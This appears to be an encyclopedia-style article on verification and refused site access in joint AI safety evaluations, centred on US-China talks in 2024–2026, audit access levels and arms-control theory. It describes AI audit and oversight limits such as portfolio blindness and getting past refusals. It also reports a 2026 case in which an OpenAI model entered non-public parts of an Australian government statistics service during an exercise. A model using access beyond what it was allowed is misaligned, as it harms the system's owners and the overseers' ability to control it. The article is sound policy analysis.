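# Verification and refused site access in joint AI safety evaluation between rival states

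## What a joint evaluation must see, and what a refusal shows

A joint safety evaluation tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, with two or more parties agreeing on the tests, running them together or sharing the results. The parties may be a company and an outside laboratory, two allied governments, or two governments that regard each other as military rivals. Rivals have a reason to take part because a model that helps its users break into computer networks or make a biological weapon can harm people in either country. They also have a reason to hold back, because a thorough test can expose the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model. The test may also show visitors the data centre where the model runs and any military work in the building.

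Disputes over joint evaluations often concern site access, meaning permission for outsiders to enter a laboratory, data centre or military facility and examine agreed items. A host can refuse access openly, by delaying, or by setting conditions the other side cannot accept. Proposals for such checks often concern the United States and China, but no public record up to October 2026 shows inspectors from either country entering the other's AI sites. Knowledge about access therefore comes mostly from outside tests of companies, and knowledge about refusal mostly from arms control.

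### Evaluation and verification

Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves, while verification checks whether another party's statements are true. For AI, the two most important statements to verify are that the model under test is the model in use and that the host has no other models of concern. A team can evaluate a model very well without learning whether either statement is true.

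Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how this happens inside companies. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, keep a portfolio of copies saved at different points in training, research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier system runs elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. They also warn of configuration drift, in which the weights stay the same but the developer relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or rewrites the standing instructions, so the earlier finding no longer holds.

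The systems missing from a joint evaluation between rival states are likely to be the ones that matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that checks on behaviour would not reveal non-public deployments, such as a large disinformation operation, a cyberattack campaign or unsafe research. Governments may also want to know a model's training history, which its answers do not show.

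Auditors can develop a statistical signature of the model they tested and use it to check whether customers are using the same model. To check for undisclosed models, they need compute accounting, a systematic record of how a developer used its computing power. A large block of unexplained chip time may mean a hidden training run, or that the developer does not know its own activities very well. Brundage and colleagues regard effective compute accounting as technically hard, and expect auditors at the lower levels of scrutiny to take developers' claims about undisclosed models on trust.

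Showing that a rule holds every time a model runs is harder still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that this would probably require substantial access and tight security around development. The most promising approach it identifies is to keep a model's weights in a few monitored locations, with enough security to stop even the developer's own staff from moving them.

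### Six levels of access

The usual terms for access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a system and reads the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes), the gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the result) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between. Casper and colleagues added the term "outside-the-box" access for code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked with black-box access and a little documentation.

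Casper and colleagues argue, partly on logical grounds, against relying on black-box access, in which auditors can only query a model and read its answers. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter. A finite set of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that none does. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to flatter its user's opinions. A black-box auditor can only look for flattery in the answers. An auditor with access to the internals could check whether the model's activations encode the user's politics. If no classifier can recover that information from the activations, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

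A test between states requires finer categories of access, because hosts may object to some kinds of black-box access and inspectors also examine the building itself.

| Level of access | Safety question it answers | Secret it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary queries | Does the model give dangerous help, or misbehave, with its normal safeguards on? | The abilities of an unreleased model, but little about how it works |
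| 2. Queries with safeguards removed | What could the model do for someone who got past its refusals and filters? | The dangerous answers themselves, and weak points in the filters |
| 3. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Which dormant abilities return after a little more training? | Methods for stripping out safety training |
| 4. Weights and internals | Does the model have abilities or hidden behaviours that ordinary questions do not bring out? | The design of the model, and possibly the model itself |
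| 5. Training records and staff | What went into the model, did the developer follow its own rules, and did it train others? | Data selection methods, use of computing power, security arrangements |
| 6. The physical site | Do the chips, and the work running on them, match the host's declaration? | Computing capacity, physical defences, and other work in the same building |

The first four levels mainly serve evaluation. Records, interviews and visits are what verification needs, though they also help evaluators to choose better tests.

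The boundaries are a matter of convention. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the white-box techniques, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data in the grey-box range. The paper also classifies access to a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, as black-box. A company dealing with a trusted laboratory may find that classification reasonable, but a government dealing with a rival probably would not, because, as the paper notes, a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack.

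Data can also be more or less sensitive than its name suggests. Charnock and colleagues report that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind each output can work out details of a model's size and architecture. According to Casper and colleagues, sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant risk, but the products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct parameters. A host that agrees to share "some internals" therefore needs its own experts to examine each request.

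Evaluators also want to keep their questions private, because a developer that knows the test can train for it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend test environments that stop the developer from watching or influencing the work. Records of a test on biological weapons may also name particular pathogens and methods, and a state that gives such questions to a rival reveals something about its own knowledge.

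Between 2024 and January 2026, some outside evaluators gained longer test periods and access to models' written reasoning, but Charnock and colleagues still found that access was inconsistent and that evaluators often could not verify the technical information they received. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but lack the time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. A longer period creates a verification problem, because the developer may change the model before release and the tested version may no longer be close enough to the released one.

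*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives black-box testing more credit, arguing that it is the minimum needed for an informative audit, works on any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. These advantages matter between rivals, who may agree to nothing beyond queries. The paper also argues that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the model being tested is the one in use, which rivals may dispute.

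Brundage and colleagues use four "assurance levels" to link auditors' access to the confidence their findings can support. An audit at the first level takes a few weeks or months, uses queries and limited documents, and cannot detect intentional concealment. The second takes months and adds samples of logs, records of computing use and staff interviews, but auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At the third level, auditors work for years with white-box access to every model and authority to examine any process. Even then, a very sceptical party would not rely on the result where the stakes were very high.

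Rival governments are sceptical parties of this kind. For them Brundage and colleagues propose the fourth level, "treaty-grade", which they explicitly connect with US-China cooperation on safety standards. It includes unannounced inspections, several audit teams with no shared dependencies, and attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the program and data it ran. In January 2026 they judged this level infeasible, but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They roughly estimate that either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. That is very little for a government, so the price is unlikely to prevent inspection, and what inspectors would learn is a greater obstacle.

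### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) set out this difficulty as a general theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arming is expensive, so agreements to limit arms should leave both sides better off. Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because states refuse inspections, since inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an attacker. They find the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

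Their model has two states. State A monitors, and state B may arm. A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and B then decides whether to invest in arms. Investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when B is open. In slightly simplified notation, B has no reason to cheat secretly when

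*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *δ* is the weight the states give to the future, *S* is the surplus the agreement creates, and *G* is what B would gain by arming successfully instead of suffering the punishment for cheating. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose. B loses it if arming succeeds, because new weapons soon become known, or if arming fails and A notices. The right side is the expected benefit of cheating, minus its cost. Better monitoring raises the left side, so the formula sets a minimum value of *τ*, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

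There is also a maximum to how far B will open up. As B opens up, A learns more about B's weaknesses and would do better in a war or an arms race. Past a certain point A would rather use this knowledge than keep the agreement, and B, expecting this, will not open that far. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspectors learned only whether B was complying, some agreement would always be available, even where B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm.

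The size of the gap depends largely on "colocated" secrets, meaning other sensitive things in the place that inspectors must see. Negotiations over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles show how a change in method can shrink the problem. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile-related facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have entered sensitive American factories. In the second round, American negotiators asked for access to one production facility and devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Specialists call such equipment an information barrier. Both sides found this lower level of transparency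 sufficient, though they knew that some violations might escape notice.

Later work in political science finds that the severity of the trade-off depends on two properties of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, since inspectors need to see more when the two look alike. The second is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy, since inspectors of a widespread technology come across more unrelated secrets. Peaceful and military nuclear material are hard to tell apart, but the nuclear industry is small and fairly isolated, and many states have accepted intrusive inspection of it. Anti-satellite weapons in the later Cold War were both hard to identify and close to other sensitive systems, and the superpowers reached no agreement on them. On this analysis, AI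 resembles anti-satellite weapons, and the prospects for limits on military AI are very poor.

That conclusion seems too strong for joint evaluation. Testers can learn whether a model can help someone make a pathogen by asking it questions, without knowing whether its owner is a ministry or a business. The pessimistic forecast applies more strongly to verification, where inspectors would be looking for undeclared systems among many legitimate ones.

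The physical scale of AI helps verification somewhat. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, because ships are large and look different from civilian vessels. Very large data centres are more like warships, while model weights are more like cyber weapons, since an inspector who has seen one copy learns nothing about where the others are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends focusing any inspections on the largest clusters of chips, with careful protection for trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* encourages developers to build AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military installations. How many other secrets are kept at an AI site is therefore partly a choice, and a government that mixes military and commercial work on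 one site will find inspections there harder to accept.

AI models also differ from older weapons in what an inspector could take away. Missile inspectors might learn how a missile worked, but they could not take the arsenal home, whereas someone who leaves with a copy of the weights has the model itself. The loss of security may therefore be slight when visitors can only run ordinary queries and rise very steeply once they have direct access to the weights, so two states might agree to every step short of that access and refuse the rest.

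Joint evaluation also requires a smaller commitment than arms control. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states are tempted to break a commitment not to arm. States that only test AI models and exchange results have made no such commitment, and the host may learn something useful about its own system, so the minimum level of transparency should be lower. It will rise if a bad result obliges the host to do something it would rather avoid, such as withdraw a model from use.

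### Reasons for refusing

A host that refuses access may be hiding a violation. Iraq concealed the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the 1991 Gulf War, and for years afterwards it hid parts of that programme and most of its biological weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman note that what Iraq hid after the war was revealed only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

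Other hosts refuse access to protect a lawful secret. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps foreign officials away from its model weights may only be protecting the weights themselves.

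A government may also use access to bargain, withholding a visit until it receives a matching visit, relief from sanctions or a change in the rules. Companies negotiate over the rules too. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. A refusal can easily have more than one motive, and it is hard to say how much of Google's claim was negotiation and how much was concern for trade secrets.

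Finally, the obstacle may be procedural. Privacy law limits access to some datasets, and export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. A developer may lack the staff to supervise visitors or the time to host them before a release. Evaluators can infer almost nothing about the model from a refusal on these grounds.

Outsiders rarely know which reason is behind a refusal, but they can change the request and watch the response. A host with a secret to protect should accept an arrangement that covers the secret and still lets inspectors answer their question, which is the principle of managed access. A host that is bargaining should eventually say what it wants in return, and a procedural problem should end when someone supplies the missing permit or moves the date. A violator has reason to object to every version of the request that would expose the violation, though it may imitate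 any of the other hosts for some time.

Iraq after 1996 shows what happens when observers skip this step. By then Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. Almost all of the obstructed visits involved sites such as Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials nevertheless took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that fear for the regime might also explain them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the resulting uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war.

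Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 hosts receive a request for very broad access and that 20 of them are violating an agreement. Violators refuse 90% of the time, so 18 of them refuse. Compliant hosts also have secrets to protect and refuse 60% of the time, which adds another 48 refusals. Violators account for 18 of the 66 refusals, so a refusal raises the chance that a host is violating the agreement only slightly, from 20% to about 27%.

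Now suppose the inspectors make a narrower request, which still bears on the violation but doesn't expose the host's unrelated secrets. Violators refuse as often as before, but only 10% of compliant hosts do. That gives 18 refusals from violators and 8 from compliant hosts, so a refusal now raises the chance of a violation to about 69%. An observer who uses the second calculation when the first is correct will be far too confident that the host is in violation. American officials seem to have made this type of mistake over Iraq.

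The improvement depends on the violators' refusal rate staying high. If the narrower visit would miss the violation, violators have less reason to refuse it. If only 30% of them refuse, again using invented figures, about 43% of refusals come from violators. Agreement to the visit is not very reassuring either, since it lowers the chance of a violation only from 20% to about 16% (14 of the 86 hosts that accept). Inspectors who narrow a request have to be sure that it excludes the host's unrelated secrets but still covers the relevant evidence.

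For commercial audits, Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that fair arbitration should settle disagreements. Rival states may have no arbitrator whom both accept, and they seldom start from the same level of trust. With the same invented refusal rates, a government's suspicion rises only from 5% to about 7% after a refusal of the broad request, while a suspicion of 50% rises to 60%. A refusal of the narrower request raises those initial suspicions to about 32% and 90%. Both governments learn a good deal from that refusal, but they may still disagree about what to do next.

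## American and Chinese government talks on AI testing, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have discussed the risks of AI since 2024. By late November 2026 they had agreed to continue the talks, to create a channel for warnings about serious incidents and, according to the American side, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government had published any text that would let one side test or inspect the other's models. They were still discussing how to talk about safety, and neither had yet had to grant or refuse the other a site visit.

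### From Geneva to Washington

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by the Chinese foreign ministry. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and announced no shared work on testing.

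In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their public accounts of the meeting, but neither said how it could check the other's compliance. An inspector would have to examine nuclear command systems, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

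President Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. They discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 7 September to confirm that AI talks would take place within weeks, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in contact on the subject, according to ifeng's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026).

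The talks took place in New York on 20 September. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed that the two countries set up a system to warn each other about AI incidents. The two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the countries' first AI dialogue, which is correct only if the Geneva meeting does not count as one.

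Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to China's account of his talks with Trump, summarised by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. At the end of the visit, both governments announced a standing dialogue and an incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts quoted in that article saw no major breakthrough but thought the working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

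### The September texts compared

The White House and China's State Council each published a short passage on AI, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. The two passages match almost sentence for sentence, so the two governments probably negotiated the wording.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
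| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one for SI incidents | Agreement to establish one for AI incidents |

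Trump prefers to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence." The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese text kept the ordinary term. Although the two names mean the same thing in most American statements, the difference could matter for the incident channel. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the system involved was only ordinary AI.

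The two governments also differed on whether the dialogue already existed. The American wording treated the September talks as its first exchange, while the Chinese wording could mean that it had yet to be set up. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department without naming it. Wallstreetcn reported the exchange in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

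The incident channel was also unfinished. On 3 October, a week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the channel as something the United States would propose. The governments had probably agreed on the idea in September and left its design for later.

Much of that design was still missing from public documents in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists three gaps: who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, and what each side should do after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash. A channel for market crashes would need different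 staff and rules from one for stolen models, because a crash would be public within minutes while a theft might stay secret for years.

An accident in Australia shows why the reporting threshold is hard to set. OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of the country's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. An official deciding whether to report a similar event to a rival government could argue against it because there was no serious damage, or for it because an American company's system had entered a foreign government's computers without permission.

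Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that if such an incident involved American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. He saw a hotline as a step in the right direction, citing Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, but argued that the United States and China still lacked shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

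LaRoche's problem is partly about verification. The government that receives an alert can examine its own networks and confirm that a break-in occurred. It cannot tell from them whether the model acted without instructions, because that evidence is in the developer's logs. To prove it gave no instructions, the other government might have to share some of those logs, and the September texts contain no arrangement for doing so.

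### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent spoke publicly about testing on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also expected exchanges on keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for alerts. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between them.

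His statement is the closest that either government has come in public to a joint safety evaluation, but it expressed an American expectation. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing before release among its subjects. Exchanging practices also requires a host to disclose much less than exchanging results would. American officials could explain how long a test should last, which abilities should delay a release and how testers get past a model's refusals without naming a model. Their Chinese counterparts would learn what Americans consider a good test, but not whether any company had run it or what the results were.

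Even exchanging methods carries some risk. Evaluators need to keep their questions private, and techniques for drawing out a model's ability to attack computer networks are useful to attackers. General advice on test design is much safer to share than the questions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, has suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, and such advice would meet his condition.

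Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account in the state-run newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control. The report does not mention military decisions or tests.

The Americans gave more detail than the Chinese. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody announced what these would contain or when officials would negotiate them. The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

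Bessent's wording changed during the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A rule for any decision would cover software that picks out a single target, while a rule for only the start of major operations might allow commanders to approve a campaign once and leave the individual strikes to machines.

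VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account referred to human control of AI in general, but the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, points out that the account named no limits on military systems. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons has firmer support because both governments put it in writing. The 2026 agreement would cover far more operations, but the public evidence for it is one American official's description.

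TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Testing a model would not help much with monitoring, because a model can be able to choose targets on its own even if the army that owns it requires an officer to approve each one. Whether the officer really considers each case depends on training, orders and time pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits commanders might come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. Humans would then have little influence on decisions they were formally involved in.

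### The November round

The next round of talks was due within days of the Shenzhen meeting, but by 17 November the governments had not announced a date. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, later gave the date as 27 November and said that both sides had confirmed it, but named no official. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. No published account confirms that it took place, and neither government has published any result from it. The Shenzhen meeting is not a substitute, because the presidents met there as part of a wider summit and released no text on testing.

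UDN also reports that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the September session, and that officials prepared the next one within the framework for economic and trade talks. This has advantages, because the two men meet often and have the authority to make bargains. But neither the US Treasury nor China's trade negotiators test AI models, so an exchange on testing would need specialists from elsewhere. The arrangement also puts AI safety alongside tariffs and chips, so either side could use one subject as leverage over another.

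As of late November 2026, neither China nor the United States had publicly agreed to let the other inspect its laboratories or data centres, or query its unreleased models. The two countries had also not publicly agreed on a test to run, a threshold for sending an alert or a procedure for settling disputes over compliance. Officials may have discussed some of these points in private. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell whether one country refused an offer of access or no offer was made.

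### Trust and limited cooperation

David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, claims that the United States could not verify Chinese commitments. If he is right, an American government that slowed its own developers in return for a Chinese promise would give up part of its lead and might get nothing for it. His argument is strongest for commitments that require a large sacrifice and are easy to break in secret, such as a limit on training powerful models and perhaps the agreement on military decisions. Technical methods might overcome this difficulty, but no verification system now operates between the two countries.

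Chan, who supports limited cooperation, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" and warns that distrust could also hinder smaller exchanges. But he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin, a prominent Chinese publication, that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to what Bessent said he expected.

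Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, organised by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, researchers from China and Western countries called for agreements on emergency preparedness, a framework requiring developers to show that their systems were safe, and independent research on verification. The signatories included Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their call for research suggests that they agreed with Sacks about the current state of verification but thought it could improve.

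The disagreement depends largely on which forms of cooperation need verification. If China gives American officials a method for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, they can try it on an American model and judge the results themselves, without knowing whether Chinese companies use it. They can check an alert about a dangerous flaw in widely used software in the same way. If an American agency told Chinese officials that an unreleased model had passed its tests, they would have to take more on trust, because they could not repeat the tests. A promise never to build a certain kind of model requires still more trust, because it covers systems that the other side may not know about.

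Sacks's argument therefore justifies caution about agreeing to restraint in return for methods and warnings, but not refusing to exchange them. These exchanges could still mislead the receiving government, because the other government might send false alerts or share methods that fail to detect its own models' worst abilities. The receiving government can limit the damage by investigating what it receives before relying on it.

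Each government has also suspected that warnings about AI serve the other's interests. Trump called fears of an existential threat a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese state-backed media described similar warnings by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, as fearmongering meant to help the United States. ChinaTechNews reports that the rhetoric had cooled by late September. However, officials who hold such views are likely to look for a hidden purpose in a request to see a laboratory.

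### What each government can see at home

The most capable AI models belong mainly to companies, so a government can share only what it learns about them. The main testing body in the United States is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Reports in October 2026 called it CAISSI. The department created it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess both American and foreign systems.

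Under that mandate, CAISI had a reason to examine models but could not require companies to provide them. CAISI also started with little money. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024, enough for only a few of the deepest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. Voluntary access can still produce good tests when a company wants them, but the company decides which model to offer.

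Chinese law regulates commercial releases more extensively. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system and issued the rules with six other bodies, including the ministries responsible for industry, science and public security. The rules do not cover models that companies do not offer to the public in China, so the most advanced internal systems may fall outside them. Much of the required testing also checks whether a service produces forbidden content, which does little to measure its ability to break into computer networks.

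Other Chinese work deals more directly with severe risks but has less legal force. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards first published in 2024, has reached version 3.0 and is not binding. China also has a safety association, announced in February 2025, that connects several research institutions and represents them abroad, but it is not a state laboratory with access to every developer. An American official who wanted to compare test results might need to talk to the internet regulator about the rules, a research institute about the methods and the security services about anything involving military use.

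These limits affect the incident channel because a warning has to pass from the developer that notices an accident to its own government, and then to the other government. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers notice 80% of serious incidents and tell their own government about half of those, and that the government passes on half of what it is told. The rival government would learn of only 20% of serious incidents, so silence on the channel would be very weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. If the first government learned of everything its developers noticed, the share would rise to 40%, even if that government were no more willing to talk to its rival.

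A ministry that has seen only a company's summary of its test results cannot say how the testers obtained them or which models they left out. If its foreign counterpart asks for evidence, the ministry must ask the company, which may refuse. The counterpart may then mistake the company's refusal for state policy. Testing methods are easier to share than results because researchers can develop them on models whose weights are public. But a method that nobody has tried on the most capable models may miss their most dangerous abilities.

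Amodei proposed a partial remedy on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work continuously inside AI companies instead of receiving a finished model shortly before its release. They could see internal systems, notice changes between versions and follow an incident while the evidence was fresh. Anthropic committed to the arrangement, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same. Amodei also argued that regulation would require the United States and China to cooperate, although he wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

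Embedded evaluators would not automatically give either government more to share. They would work for a third party, and their contracts might bar them from telling even American officials what they saw. Before their findings could reach the incident channel, the US government would have to obtain the right to receive them and then decide which ones China could see. A promise by two American companies also does not give evaluators access to Chinese laboratories. Chinese officials would need a similar source of information before they could reply with more than their own companies' assurances.

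## Refused access to models and companies in 2026

Four refusals of access became public between April and September 2026, while American and Chinese officials were arranging their talks. No agreement gave anyone a right of access, so none of the four was a refusal of an agreed inspection. The British case concerned a safety test. The other three concerned permission to use a model or to meet company leaders, but they show how each side treats the other's requests and interprets a refusal.

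| Refusal | What the other party wanted | Reason stated in public | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic turns down a Chinese think-tank member | Chinese access to Claude Mythos Preview | None | None reported |
| June: the US government bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Continued use of the models | National security, without details | Anthropic's other models |
| July: leading Chinese technology companies do not meet a US commission | Meetings with industry leaders | None | Meetings with officials, think tanks and other industry representatives |
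| September: Anthropic reportedly leaves out UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute | A test of Mythos 5.1 before release | None | None reported |

### The request in Singapore

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model was very good at finding weaknesses in software, and the company thought a general release might cause a cybersecurity crisis. Anthropic gave it to the US government and more than 40 companies and other organisations so they could find and repair flaws before attackers used them.

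The same month, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials to give Beijing access to the company's most advanced AI model, and they refused. She made the request in Singapore, outside the formal sessions of a meeting organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation. This account comes from La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed people briefed on the conversations. Anthropic and Carnegie's organiser declined to discuss the request, and a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said he was not familiar with the exchange.

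The request was unofficial, but American officials told La Nación that the Chinese government had almost certainly approved and directed it. They offered no public evidence, though they may be right, since governments often use unofficial meetings to prepare for formal diplomacy. If they are wrong, Anthropic only turned down a suggestion from another conference guest, and the episode is weak evidence about Chinese policy.

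Staff at the White House National Security Council were alarmed to hear about the conversation. Some officials saw it as a further sign that Beijing would try every route to the most powerful American model. The request probably encouraged this view because, as reported, the representative asked for access to the model without proposing a test with agreed questions, a time limit or supervision. Anthropic is not reported to have suggested anything narrower.

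Chinese officials nevertheless argued on safety grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to control their latest models so tightly, because China needed the models to find vulnerabilities in its own software and defend its critical infrastructure. An attacker with Mythos might find a flaw that a defender without it had missed. Chinese customers benefit when an American company repairs a product they use, but the companies with access to Mythos have little reason to examine the Chinese-made software that runs a Chinese power station.

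Chinese officials also had reason to worry about who else was using Mythos. According to former American officials, some in Washington hoped that continued delays in China's access to advanced chips would give US intelligence agencies time to use the model to enter sensitive Chinese networks. Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that by August, Chinese officials privately feared the model could become an offensive cyber weapon.

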